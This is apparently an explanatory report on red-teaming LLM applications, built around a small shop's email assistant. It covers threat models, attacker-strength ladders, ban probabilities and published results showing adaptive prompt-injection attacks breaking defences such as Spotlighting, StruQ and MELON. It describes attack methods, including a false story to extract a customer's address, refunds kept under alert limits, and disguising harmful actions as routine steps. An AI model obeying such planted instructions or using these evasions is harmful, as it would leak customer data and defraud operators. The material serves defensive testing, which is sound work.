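Suppose the testers start with the leaked address and work backwards. The address can reach a stranger if the assistant includes it in a reply, but the assistant has to look up the order first. It may look up the order when an employee asks it to handle an email that seems to be about that order. The stranger therefore needs to know the customer's name and have a believable story, such as having changed email address and wanting to check where a parcel is going.

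No permission gate checks that the sender owns the order, so the shop depends on the model to detect the deception. The guardrail may not help, because it checks for planted instructions and this email contains only a polite question and a false statement.

The testers should also work forwards from everything an outsider can interact with. This would lead them to the address field, which they could easily miss if they thought only about emails. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend covering older kinds of weakness as well. For example, the stranger might phone the shop and ask an employee for the address, or guess an employee's password. If a phone call works, making the assistant more suspicious will not protect the customer. The owner may still leave phone calls out of the test to save money, but should do so deliberately.

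A red team could also test an attack that stays under the refund limits. The shop's alert goes out when a day's refunds pass $1,000, so if nobody else received a refund, a criminal group could claim 22 refunds of $45 each day, or $990 in total, without triggering it. Each refund would also be under the $50 approval threshold. With 200 accounts and one delivered $45 order on each, the group could take $9,000 in ten days. The attack might fail if employees noticed so many complaints about missing parcels.

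The testers should look at what the employee sees when approving a larger refund. If the approval window shows only the assistant's own description of the refund, an email that misleads the assistant may mislead the employee too. Microsoft recommends generating the description from the action the assistant is about to take.

### What catalogues of attacks add

The best-known catalogue of attacks on AI systems is ATLAS, a public knowledge base run by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. It describes attackers' tactics and techniques, along with defences and case studies. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), it contained 66 techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025. It has since grown, and Cunningham and Dotter report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026) that MITRE now updates it monthly.

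ATLAS also rates the evidence for each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realised. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research setting. Red teams can filter the catalogue by this rating to avoid mistaking a laboratory result for a common attack. In February, MITRE (2026) mapped attacks involving the agent OpenClaw to ATLAS to find the techniques that attackers depended on most. A team can learn a lot by testing a technique that several attack routes share.

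OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a top-ten list of risks for LLM applications. The list is much shorter than ATLAS and its categories are broader, so a small company can go through it in one meeting. Both catalogues help testers find routes they overlooked, and give testers and developers common names for problems.

Red teams cannot tell from a catalogue of attacks which techniques matter for a particular product. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 198 works on attacks and defences and notes that it has become hard to identify which threats apply to a specific design.

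Microsoft's seven new categories show the difficulty, because not all of them apply to the shop. In one, an agent lies to other agents about its permissions, but the shop has only one agent. In another, an agent is misled by what appears on a screen, but the shop's assistant does not operate a screen. A third, in which text from early in a session affects later decisions, may well apply. If an employee handles several emails in one conversation, the first could influence how the assistant treats the second customer.

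Microsoft calls its list a tool for threat modelling, "not a compliance checklist". It recommends asking whether each failure can occur, under what conditions, and whether any control would prevent or detect it. But it also tells red teams to treat all seven categories as mandatory. The shop would do better to consider all seven, test those that apply, and write down why it skipped the others.

Past incidents and threat intelligence (information about actual attackers and their methods) help red teams judge how likely an attack is. Most of the few data-stealing injections found in the web scan targeted customer-support agents, which is a reason to take the stranger's scenario seriously, but there were too few cases to estimate a probability.

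### How ordinary security chooses scenarios

Ordinary security teams have long practised adversary emulation, which means copying the documented behaviour of particular attackers. Many use ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems. MITRE ATT&CK's *Adversary Emulation Plans* gives a plan for imitating the hacking group APT3 and explains that MITRE writes plans only for groups that test defences in a distinctive way. MITRE's *Adversary Emulation* collection covers other groups, such as Sandworm and Turla, and includes "micro" plans for behaviour that many attackers share.

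Europe's financial sector has a more formal procedure called TIBER-EU. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Targeted Threat Intelligence Report Guidance* (2025) describes how a specialist provider prepares the scenarios. The provider studies the bank's critical functions and what an outsider can find out about it, including leaked passwords. It then ranks possible attackers by intent and capability, gives evidence that each would target the bank, and explains why it excluded others.

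Next, the provider drafts a longlist, generally of at least six scenarios. The head of the small team that manages the test inside the bank picks at least three. The provider's scenarios must include an attack on the availability of a service, one on the integrity of data and one on the confidentiality of information. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) requires the testers' plan to state each simulated attacker's intent, motivation, goals and target.

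Much of this would work for an LLM application. Separating intent from capability is useful because a prankster and a fraudster may have the same access but want different things. Asking about availability, integrity and confidentiality also helps reveal gaps. The shop's team has already thought of false refunds and leaked addresses, but might not have considered someone flooding the inbox so that real customers get no answer.

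Imitating named groups is less useful for now, because few attackers of LLM applications have a documented history. The shop would get more from something like a micro plan, based on a widely used technique. MITRE has started work on such tests for AI. Cunningham and Dotter describe initial scenarios in which testers use prompt injection against organisations' chatbots, with code that lets them choose the model.

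The full banking procedure would also cost far too much for a small shop, since European Union rules adopted in February 2025 require at least 12 weeks of active testing. But the shop can take an afternoon to write a longlist of attackers and its reasons for excluding some of them.

### Ranking the scenarios

For very large systems, Microsoft's guidance recommends setting priorities by a harm's impact and using its likelihood to choose the response. For instance, staff can handle rare failures by hand, while frequent ones need automatic controls. Risk managers often rank harms by likelihood multiplied by impact, but the guidance argues that this fails at such a scale, where something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day.

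The argument about scale is weaker for a small company. At 200 emails a day, a one-in-a-million failure will happen about once in 14 years. Even at Microsoft's scale, multiplication works if likelihood is measured as the expected number of failures per year instead of the chance of failure per interaction. A better reason for caution is that attackers, unlike random users, look for the one email in a million that works and can send it again once they find it.

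The ranking should also account for uncertainty, because a test is most valuable when the owner cannot predict the result. The code that rejects refunds above $100 needs only an ordinary software test. The shop already knows that no code prevents the assistant from looking up the wrong person's order, so the shop would probably learn more by adding a check first and having the red team attack that.

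The table ranks five scenarios for the shop as it stands. All the numbers are invented.

| Rank | Attacker and goal | Access | Budget | Success condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A stranger wants a particular customer's home address. | Can email the inbox and read replies; knows the customer's name and one recent purchase | One week, 20 emails, several free email accounts | A reply contains the address of a fictitious customer whom the testers added to the database. |
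| 2 | A criminal group wants refunds on goods that arrived. | 200 customer accounts, each with a delivered $45 order; can read replies | Two weeks, 600 emails | The shop refunds 20 delivered orders in one day without an alert or an employee noticing. |
| 3 | A customer wants a refund while keeping the goods. | One account with a delivered $45 order; can read replies | One evening, ten emails | The shop makes a refund that its written policy does not allow. |
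| 4 | A prankster wants an embarrassing reply to post online. | Can email the inbox and read replies; has no order | One afternoon, 30 emails | A reply contains something on a list of unacceptable statements that the shop wrote beforehand. |
| 5 | Testers look for harms that the other scenarios missed. | Anything that a customer or stranger can reach | Two working days | The assistant breaks one of the shop's "never" rules, or the owner agrees that a new rule is needed. |

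Few people would try to obtain a stranger's address, but the shop could not undo the leak and the victim might be in danger. The outcome is also hard to predict, since it depends on how the model responds to a convincing story. The refund group could take thousands of dollars, and the shop has never tested whether its alert and its employees would stop them. A single dishonest customer is much more likely, but can take only $45. Pranksters are probably common too, and would do more damage to a famous brand than to a small shop.

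The testers don't have to run the scenarios in this order. According to the ECB's guidance, a conspicuous scenario can affect when the others should run. The refund group's emails might make the employees more wary, so the shop could run that test last.

The shop should also record which attacks it left out and why. An employee could try to get malware from the assistant, but could get the same help elsewhere and would risk being caught. A poisoned model is the AI developer's responsibility, because the shop does not train models. Someone could flood the inbox, but this would not run up the shop's AI bill, since the assistant works only when an employee gives it a task. The shop might still test this later, because a flood could delay replies to customers.

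### Does realism mean preparing for the last attack?

Much adversary emulation is based on past incidents, so it may prepare an owner only for attacks that have already happened. A member of MITRE's product evaluation team says the team starts with "what is relevant and prevalent" and uses attacks that have really occurred. Catalogues of observed attacks also lag behind the attackers. For example, MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) lists an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure among October's additions, so a team relying on the previous edition would not have found it there.

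Old attacks remain dangerous for a long time, and many people copy them. The attack on Cline came eight days after a researcher published the weakness, so a test based on that publication would have been worth running. Predictions can also be wrong. Microsoft's first list of agent failures consisted largely of predictions, and a year of testing confirmed some, contradicted others and revealed failures that nobody had anticipated. A team that tested only those predictions would have wasted some of its effort and missed the unanticipated failures.

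The banking rules are meant to address both problems. The ECB tells providers not to rely on historical data alone and to consider what an attacker might do next. The European Union also allows one of the selected scenarios to use a plausible invented threat instead of a known one, which the ECB calls "scenario X". This scenario is optional, so a bank that tests the minimum of three scenarios can base one or none of them on an invented threat.

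Such a limit makes sense because it is hard to judge whether an invented threat is realistic, and testers may prefer a spectacular attack to a likely one. But an owner who allows no exploration will learn only about dangers that someone has already written down. The shop's list reserves one in five scenarios for open exploration. No study has established the right share, but an owner with a new kind of application and few relevant incidents to learn from should probably choose a larger one.

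Exploration works best when the owner specifies the harms to look for and leaves the methods open. The testers might begin by asking the assistant which tools it has, which often helped Microsoft's team. They might also try odd attachments or write in a language that the shop's employees do not speak. If they find a problem, the shop can turn it into an ordinary scenario with a fixed success condition and repeat it after every change to the model, the instructions or the tools.

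## How strong an attacker should a test assume?

In the shop's top-ranked scenario, the stranger who wants a customer's address has one week, 20 emails and no knowledge of the assistant's instructions. Many security researchers would consider this attacker too weak and would give the testers the system prompt, a description of every filter and plenty of computing power. Others reply that such a test measures a danger the shop doesn't face.

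### The case for a powerful attacker

The case begins with a rule for military ciphers that Auguste Kerckhoffs, a professor of German, published in 1883. According to Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can change a key quickly but cannot easily replace a whole cipher, so only the key should have to stay secret. Applied to LLM applications, the argument runs as follows:

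1. Attackers will eventually learn how a defence works.
2. They will be able to afford the computing power they need, because costs keep falling.
3. A defence that stops a powerful attacker will also stop weaker ones.
4. A test should therefore assume an attacker who knows the design and has ample computing power.

There is good evidence that designs leak. Microsoft's red team could often learn about an agent's design just by asking the agent. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) points out that defences that relied on obscurity have repeatedly proved unreliable in machine learning.

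The code that rejects refunds above $100 meets Kerckhoffs's standard, because it works just as well if every customer knows the limit. A secret list of suspicious phrases doesn't, because it becomes much weaker once attackers can read it and avoid the phrases. The model itself has no small secret, like a cryptographic key, that the shop could replace after a leak to make the model safe again.

Nasr and colleagues want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much computing power it takes to break. Good ciphers also depend on the computing power needed to break them, but no current technology can supply that much. Nasr and colleagues would not give the same credit to a defence that a cluster of graphics processors could beat in 24 hours.

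However, the cost of a day on such a cluster may strongly deter someone who wants a $45 refund. That depends on how often the attacker can reuse the result. An attack that costs $2,000 to prepare isn't worth it if it works on only one order, but if it works on every shop that uses the same model, it pays for itself after 45 refunds.

The third premise is true of an ideal attacker, who could always copy a weaker one. Schwinn and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for tests to assume a powerful attacker. Let δ* be the largest harmful change in a model's output that any permitted attack could cause. Every attack that testers find gives a lower bound on δ*. White-box access allows the strongest attacks, so it should bring that bound closer to the true value.

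Real red teams fall short of this ideal. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that people jailbroke most leading models by rewording requests in simple ways that automated attacks had not found. They also note that automated attacks did worse than skilled people, even with access to a model's internals.

### The case for a realistic attacker

Wang and colleagues at Scale AI want tests to reflect the harm attackers could do to a real product. Most people who attack a product can see only its outputs, and bans and patches limit how much they can experiment. An attack that needs unlimited queries may therefore be a poor guide to the product's actual risk.

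Wang and colleagues suggest questions for judging whether a threat model is realistic. The table paraphrases them and answers them for the shop's stranger.

| Question | Answer for the stranger |
|---|---|
| Is the attacker a user or an outside party? | An outsider who can email the inbox |
| What do they want the application to do? | Send a reply containing one customer's home address |
| What is their motive? | To find that person |
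| How many attackers are there, and what computing power do they have? | One person with an ordinary computer |
| Do they know which model they are dealing with, or could they find out? | Not at first, but the assistant might tell them |
| What access do they have? | Less than black-box access |
| Can they probe repeatedly? | Yes, but an employee may notice after a number of strange emails |

White-box tests often give the attacker too much access, but Wang and colleagues also criticise them for giving the attacker too few options. Someone who holds a model's weights can usually fine-tune the model (train it a little further), and a few rounds are generally enough to break its safeguards, so they don't need a clever jailbreak. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks, nevertheless assumes that white-box attackers have full access to the weights but cannot fine-tune the model.

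This objection works for jailbreaks, because the attacker wants forbidden content and can get it from a private copy of the model, but not for indirect prompt injection, because retraining a private copy doesn't change the copy the victim uses. White-box access would be a realistic assumption if the shop ran an open-weight model, since an attacker could download the same weights and use them to refine an email before sending it. Wang and colleagues also accept that white-box tests can help developers strengthen a model before they offer it through a black-box service.

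A realistic threat model also limits what the attacker can change. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), which proposes a defence against prompt injection, criticises earlier work for letting attackers modify an agent's environment however they like. It restricts its own attackers to realistic routes, such as web pages and inbox messages.

Even threat models from industry can be generous to the attacker in one respect and strict in another. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that Uber uses for its customer-facing agents. Its threat model, which the paper calls practical, gives a malicious user unlimited queries but does not let them see the system prompt. The test therefore allows for a persistent attacker, but makes the more optimistic assumption that the system prompt stays secret.

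The two sides are partly answering different questions. Schwinn and colleagues say that robustness research aims more at long-term improvement than at protecting today's products. A researcher testing whether a new defence is sound should remove as many artificial obstacles to the attacker as possible. A shop owner deciding whether to launch next month also needs to know how much protection those obstacles provide. The two sides still disagree about how long the obstacles will last, because a secret can leak and an expensive attack can become cheap after the launch.

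### Where the call for realism came from

Calls for realism predate LLM applications. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues argued that a useful threat model should be one in which no practical attack or defence always succeeds. They also argued that a beatable defence can still be worth having, and gave the example of statistical malware detectors. Companies often deploy these detectors assuming that a motivated attacker could fool them, but use them where attackers have little financial reason to try.

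Four years later, Apruzzese and colleagues looked for real attackers who used gradients, the calculations that show how to change an input to mislead a model. They found none in the AI Incident Database. They then examined web pages that had left a commercial phishing detector uncertain, about 9,000 of them in July 2022 alone. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and some of the others used tricks known for decades.

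Apruzzese and colleagues admitted that they could not prove real attackers never compute gradients. A victim may see that an attack worked without learning how the attacker prepared it. Attackers can now also search for weaknesses on a large scale without gradients by having one language model write and revise attacks on another.

Apruzzese and colleagues also warned against using the number of queries as the only measure of the resources an attacker spends. In a 2021 competition to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their own expertise, so the team with fewer queries may have spent more human time. Of the 88 papers on attacking machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues found at leading security conferences, only three gave a cost in money, and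 none counted human effort.

### How natural is the text, and how much computation does it take?

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) tried to compare jailbreaks more fairly in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. Some jailbreaks look like ordinary requests while others end in gibberish, and the computation needed to produce them varies greatly. They therefore required every jailbreak to look reasonably like natural text, and reported the total number of arithmetic operations used to make it.

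They measure naturalness by counting which tokens follow which in a collection of a trillion tokens. From these counts they estimate *P*(*w*ₙ | *w*ₙ₋₁), the probability of each token given the one before it. The perplexity of a window of *W* tokens is

(∏ 1/*P*(*w*ₙ | *w*ₙ₋₁))^(1/(*W*−1)),

where the product runs over the *W* − 1 neighbouring pairs. If every token in the window had a 1 in 100 chance of following the previous one, the perplexity would be 100. Boreiko and colleagues use windows of eight tokens and set the limit at 38,276, which 99.9% of their natural text satisfies. The limit is therefore very lenient, and mainly excludes strings of tokens that almost never occur together.

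The limit stopped the original versions of the two attacks that produce gibberish, but Boreiko and colleagues adapted them to it. The table gives attack success rates, counted per harmful request and averaged across ten models that are now old.

| Attack | How it works | Without the limit | Adapted to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | Tries random changes and keeps those that help | 89% | 82% |
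| GCG | Uses gradients to choose changes | 28% | 24% |
| PAIR | Has a language model rewrite the request | 13% | 13% |

The limit barely slowed an attacker who took it into account, but a test that used only the original PRS attack would have made it look like an excellent defence. Boreiko and colleagues underestimated the attacker at first. Their earlier workshop version, *A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, reported that even the best attacks struggled to exceed 40%, and concluded that models were less vulnerable than people had believed. The team then spoke to the designers of PRS and built a stronger adaptation. Reasonable constraints on the attacker can still produce a misleading score if the testers don't try hard enough within them.

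The threat model is only partly realistic. For example, it lets attackers see the model's weights and limits them to a single message. Naturalness is also a poor measure of danger for the shop, because a stranger can write an ordinary email that contains a lie.

### How much protection does a ban give?

A simple calculation shows why limits on attackers matter. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that each failure leads to a ban with probability *d*. An attempt can succeed, with probability *p*, or fail and lead to a ban, with probability (1 − *p*)*d*. Otherwise the attacker is back where they started and tries again. The probability of success before a ban is therefore

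*P* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

With *p* = 0.02 and *d* = 0.10, this is 0.02/0.118, or about 17%. The bans help a great deal, because without them an attacker who never gave up would eventually succeed. But an attacker with ten fresh accounts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *P*)¹⁰, or about 84%. The table shows how the results change with the assumptions.

| Success per attempt (*p*) | Ban after a failure (*d*) | Success with one account | Success with ten accounts |
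|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 17% | 84% |
| 2% | 50% | 4% | 33% |
| 0.2% | 10% | 2% | 18% |

The criminal group in the shop's second scenario has 200 accounts, which would give it at least a 98% chance of getting one attack through in every row of the table. Wang and colleagues recommend research into sybil detection, which means recognising when many accounts belong to the same person. If the shop could link the ten accounts in the first row and ban them all together, the attacker's chance would fall from 84% back to 17%.

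The formula assumes that *p* and *d* stay constant, but an attacker may learn from failures, which raises *p*, and an owner may patch the weakness, which lowers *p*. It also assumes that accounts are free and unlinked, that the attacker never gives up, and that one success is enough. If the attacker needs many successes, as the refund group does, a ban after the first one can still prevent most of the harm. An owner who relies on bans should also have the red team attack the monitoring, because otherwise *d* is only a guess.

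These assumptions fit indirect prompt injection poorly. A person who plants instructions on a web page has no account with the application, and banning the user who asked the agent to read the page would punish the victim. The owner may never notice a failed attempt, and the attacker may not know it happened. Repeated attempts are also not independent, because an agent that ignores a page once will probably ignore it again.

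The attacker can also do most of the experimenting in private. *From Shield to Target* (2026) studies planted text that makes a guardrail waste computing power. Its attacker refines the text offline against a stand-in guardrail whose full output is visible, then waits for an agent to come across it. The attacker cannot make an agent read the text, but failed attempts during preparation carry no risk of a ban. The shop can block its email attackers' addresses, but they can get new ones for free.

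### What do extra access and extra attempts change?

In a July 2026 experiment, Shkolnikov (*Composable Trust for Language Models*) compared attackers with different levels of access. The defence tested first has the model reduce untrusted text to plain factual statements, and a permission gate decides which actions to allow. Against a fixed set of planted instructions, the model's answers resisted 94% of attacks.

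Shkolnikov then had another model adapt its attacks in 30 scenarios, with up to ten attacks in each. In one version, the attacker was an insider who knew the defence and built a replica of its text-cleaning step. In another, the attacker saw only the application's outputs. The defence held in 87% of scenarios against both attackers. The successful attacks changed the task or format of an answer, for instance to a translation or a haiku. The gate blocked all 12 attempts to trigger an unauthorised action.

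Inside knowledge may still help an attacker. With only 30 scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for each result runs from 70% to 95%, so the test could have missed a substantial difference. Shkolnikov also gave the output-only attacker a judge that reported whether each attempt had worked, which a real outsider would have to build. And a budget of ten gives an attacker little chance to use knowledge of the design.

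*The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) found that the effect of a stronger attacker depends on the defence. A keyword filter let through 20% of static attacks, but 47% once the attacker could rewrite them. A confirmation gate, which allows risky actions only if the platform has recorded the user's approval, let none through, even when the attacker knew the system prompt and the filter's keywords. Yin calls this attacker white-box, although it did not use the model's weights.

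Written instructions to the model also kept the success rate at zero. With only the instructions, the model proposed the forbidden action in 33% of cases but did not produce a command that could run. With the gate in place, the informed attacker got the model to propose the action in 57% of cases, and the gate blocked it every time. The instructions also stopped the agent from completing any of 20 legitimate tasks. Yin expects a stronger attack to defeat the instructions eventually, whereas an attacker would have to tamper with the platform's records to defeat the gate.

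Extra attempts can matter as much as extra knowledge. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had up to 150 queries, but only 66% at the largest budget tested. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 500-round campaigns to make models reveal protected information. The strongest defences that relied on the model failed after 247 to 277 rounds, so a 200-round test would have missed their failure. An output filter leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

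The shop would probably notice 247 emails from one stranger. The result still matters if the stranger can practise on a similar assistant elsewhere and send the shop only the version that works.

### Testing at several strengths

A practical compromise is to test the same goal against attackers of several stated strengths. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which proposes a defence for robots controlled by language models, does this with three levels of access. Its black-box tests measure exposure to people who interact with the robot normally. The grey-box tests show what happens if the general design becomes public. The white-box tests show whether the defence still works against an attacker who knows its complete rules.

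The table extends this idea into a ladder for an LLM application. Each result supports a different conclusion.

| Attacker | If an attack succeeds, the owner can say | If every attack fails, the owner can say |
|---|---|---|
| Copies public attacks without adapting them | Almost anyone could do this. | The application resisted these particular attacks. |
| Has a real outsider's knowledge, access and budget | This is a realistic danger now. | These testers failed within this budget. |
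| Has an outsider's knowledge but many accounts and thousands of attempts | Persistence is enough, unless monitoring stops it. | The defence withstood this much persistence. |
| Knows the instructions, filters and limits, and can practise on a copy | The weakness exists, and secrecy may be all that protects it. | There is some evidence that the defence does not depend on secrecy. |
| Can also see the model's weights and internal states | The model has a weakness, but outsiders may not be able to find it. | The defence withstood the strongest attacks these testers could build. |

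Successful attacks near the top of the table are the most alarming because the attacker needed little. An attack that fails is most reassuring near the bottom, provided that the testers were competent and made a serious effort. The weakest attacker is worth including because the test takes little effort and a defence that fails it is hard to excuse. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, uses publicly circulating prompts for this reason. If a defence fails against them, there is no basis for claiming that it would resist adaptive attacks.

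Testers can also use the ladder to check their own work. Gilmer and colleagues use the term "hardness inversion" for when a defence appears to do better against a strictly more powerful attacker. This usually means that the testers used the extra power badly, since the stronger attacker could have copied the weaker one. In Yin's results, for example, a model defended only by written instructions proposed the forbidden action in 37% of cases under the adaptive attacker but in 33% under the better-informed one. Such a small gap may be due to chance, but a large one would be a reason to repeat the test.

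This check works only if the stronger attacker has everything the weaker one has. An attacker with white-box access and ten attempts may do worse than an outsider with 10,000 attempts, even if the testers make no mistakes. Testers should therefore change knowledge, access and budget one at a time where possible, and state all three in the report. Wang and colleagues add that testers should describe how their own skills, resources and motivation differ from those of real attackers.

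The shop cannot run every scenario at every strength. For the stolen address, it could give the testers the system prompt and the filter's rules from the start, because they have only a few days and a real attacker may have months to work them out. If the testers get the address, a second group without this information could try with the stranger's 20 emails. If the second group failed, that would suggest the danger is less immediate, but customers' privacy may still depend on nobody learning how the assistant works. The shop could then add code that lets the assistant look up an order only when the email comes from the email address on that order.

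## Why do defences that pass benchmarks fail against attackers who adapt?

Most published scores for defences measure how well they hold up against the weakest attacker on that ladder, who copies known attacks and never revises them. The scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test cases. In AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for agents, the agent does everyday tasks in simulated applications. Some of the emails and files it reads contain planted instructions, which are identical for every defence tested.

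*The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr and colleagues, tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt in October 2025. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, broke all 12. Attack success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although most of their developers had reported rates near zero. The paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

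### Four attackers and twelve defences

The paper uses four kinds of attacker, and all of them follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some text, scores how well it worked, selects the best attempts so far and updates how it produces new ones.

| Attacker | How it finds better attacks |
|---|---|
| Gradient-based | Uses the model's internal calculations to choose which tokens to change, which requires white-box access |
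| Reinforcement learning | Trains an attacking model by rewarding it for text that comes closer to working |
| Search | Has a language model rewrite earlier attempts, guided by the target's responses and by another model's score from 1 to 10 |
| Human | More than 500 people compete online for $20,000 in prizes |

The team tested each defence with the attackers it expected to work best, rather than with every attacker. It used gradients only once, because it considers them unreliable for text. The table shows results per test case, and attackers could make many attempts on each. The team tested the defences on different benchmarks, so small differences between rows mean little.

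| Family | Defence | How it is supposed to work | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Markers separate trusted text from untrusted text. | Above 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt sandwiching | The application repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. | Above 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | An automatically tuned instruction discourages harmful answers. | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | The model trains on attacks to learn to resist jailbreaks. | 100% |
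| Training | StruQ | The model trains to ignore instructions inside data. | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | The model gets similar training, aimed at agents. | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A guardrail flags text that looks like an attack. | 90% or more |
| Filtering | PIGuard | A similar guardrail uses different training data. | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | The application checks whether a text stops a model from repeating a secret word. | 100% |
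| Secret knowledge | MELON | The application runs the agent again with a different request and compares its actions. | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against the first two prompting defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The 1% overstates how well Spotlighting works, because it was measured with Spotlighting added to the MetaSecAlign model, which was already trained to resist such attacks. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same fixed attack succeeded in 28% of cases with Spotlighting and 30% with no defence.

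The comparison is also between one fixed attack and a search that could try up to 800 times per case. Extra attempts alone would raise the success rate, but the search seldom needed many. When it succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries was 13 with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. The stranger in the shop example can send 20 emails, but would get much less feedback than the search, which could see the agent's output and the filters' confidence scores.

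### How people compared with the search program

In the human competition, participants wrote text to plant in AgentDojo, watched the agent respond and tried again. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence that both people and the search program attacked. The search program succeeded on 69% of them.

This compares the efforts of up to about 500 people per scenario with a single run of a program whose results varied a lot between runs. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

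The success rates per attempt are more mixed. For one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON reduced the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. With Spotlighting, the rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash was higher, at 43.7% against 28.8% without it. These figures are rough because the competition tried each defence on only one pair of tasks. But they suggest that a defence can fail against a determined crowd and still force attackers to make many more attempts for each success, which helps an owner who can ban people after failed attempts.

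### Why did each kind of defence fail?

Prompting defences ask the model to pay more attention to the user's request. Prompt sandwiching, for example, repeats the request. One successful attack on it presented the harmful action as a step that had to come before the user's task. Repeating the request does not help, because the harmful step looks like part of it. The same types of attack worked with and without the prompting defences.

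Defences that rely on training tend to overfit, so the model learns to resist the attacks it has seen but not attacks in general. An attacker using reinforcement learning got around such training by imitating messages from the system. Adding more attacks to the training data may not prevent overfitting. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on examples from an automated attacker, but most of the examples followed two templates. The average success rate of unfamiliar fixed attacks fell from 33% to 20%, but the rate for one family of them rose from 26% to 31%. An adaptive search still succeeded in 40% of its cases.

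Filters have trouble with attacks that read like ordinary business. One text that got past the Protect AI filter described deleting a file as a routine part of rescheduling a meeting. A real company might have such a rule, and the filter has no way to check. A stricter filter would block more genuine messages, and these filters already block many. Adding either Protect AI or PIGuard cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

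Data Sentinel tells a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the text under examination, and flags the text if the model fails. The search program learned to write text that let the model repeat the word and then do the attacker's task. MELON replaces the user's request with a request for a summary, and raises an alarm if the agent still takes the same actions. An attacker who knows this can write an instruction that applies only when the agent is not summarising. The search program succeeded in 76% of cases without knowing the design, so keeping the design secret gave only modest protection, as Kerckhoffs's principle would suggest.

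The judge can also be a weak point. Many jailbreak tests use a model to decide whether an answer is harmful, and text that fools one model may fool another. In the tests of StruQ, the attacking program could choose which phrase the target should produce. It scored highly by repeating a string many times, which made the target likely to echo it, but this was not evidence about the defence. The team therefore checked the successful attacks by hand. The human competition's automatic scoring also made mistakes, and human judges settled the appeals.

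He et al. trace many of these failures to defences that check whether a text looks or behaves like a known attack, when they should check whether the agent's next action follows from the user's request. Attackers can keep rewriting the text they plant, but they cannot change the user's request.

### The same thing happened with images

The same failure occurred earlier in research on adversarial examples, which are slightly altered images that make a classifier give the wrong label. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts that many defences for image classifiers did well against fixed attacks, until Athalye, Carlini and Wagner adapted the attacks to them in 2018. Developers then began testing their own defences with adaptive attacks, but in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defences that had passed such tests. An adaptive test by a defence's own developer is therefore weak evidence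 too. One approach, generating fresh attacks throughout the model's training, did give lasting protection, at least against the kinds of attack it covered. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a later paper that Carlini and Tramèr worked on, points out that simple programs needing little computation broke image defences better than any person could, but nobody has an equally reliable program for attacking language models.

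### How large is the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks?

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, published seven months before *The Attacker Moves Second*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) broke eight defences on agents that ran on two small models. They took 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of planted instructions that tell an agent to harm its user or steal data. They added a string of tokens to each instruction and used white-box access to tune the string against the defence. Every defence then failed in more than half the cases.

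One filter flagged 61% of the original attacks on the agent built on Vicuna-7B, but only 1% of the tuned ones. Another defence paraphrased incoming text to destroy tuned strings. The team beat it by adding a second string, chosen to make the paraphrasing model reproduce the first. On Llama3-8B, the original attacks succeeded in only 9% of cases even with no defence. After tuning, they succeeded in more than half the cases against every defence tried on that model, so the 9% figure was mostly due to the poor quality of the original attacks.

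He and colleagues measured the gap without white-box access. For each defence, they compared the most successful of several fixed attacks with the most successful of six adaptive ones. The table gives both attacks' success rates per case on Qwen3-4B, another small model.

| Defence | Best fixed attack | Best adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 52.5% |
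| Prompt sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| PromptGuard | 31.2% | 57.5% |
| Data Sentinel | 33.6% | 50.0% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% |

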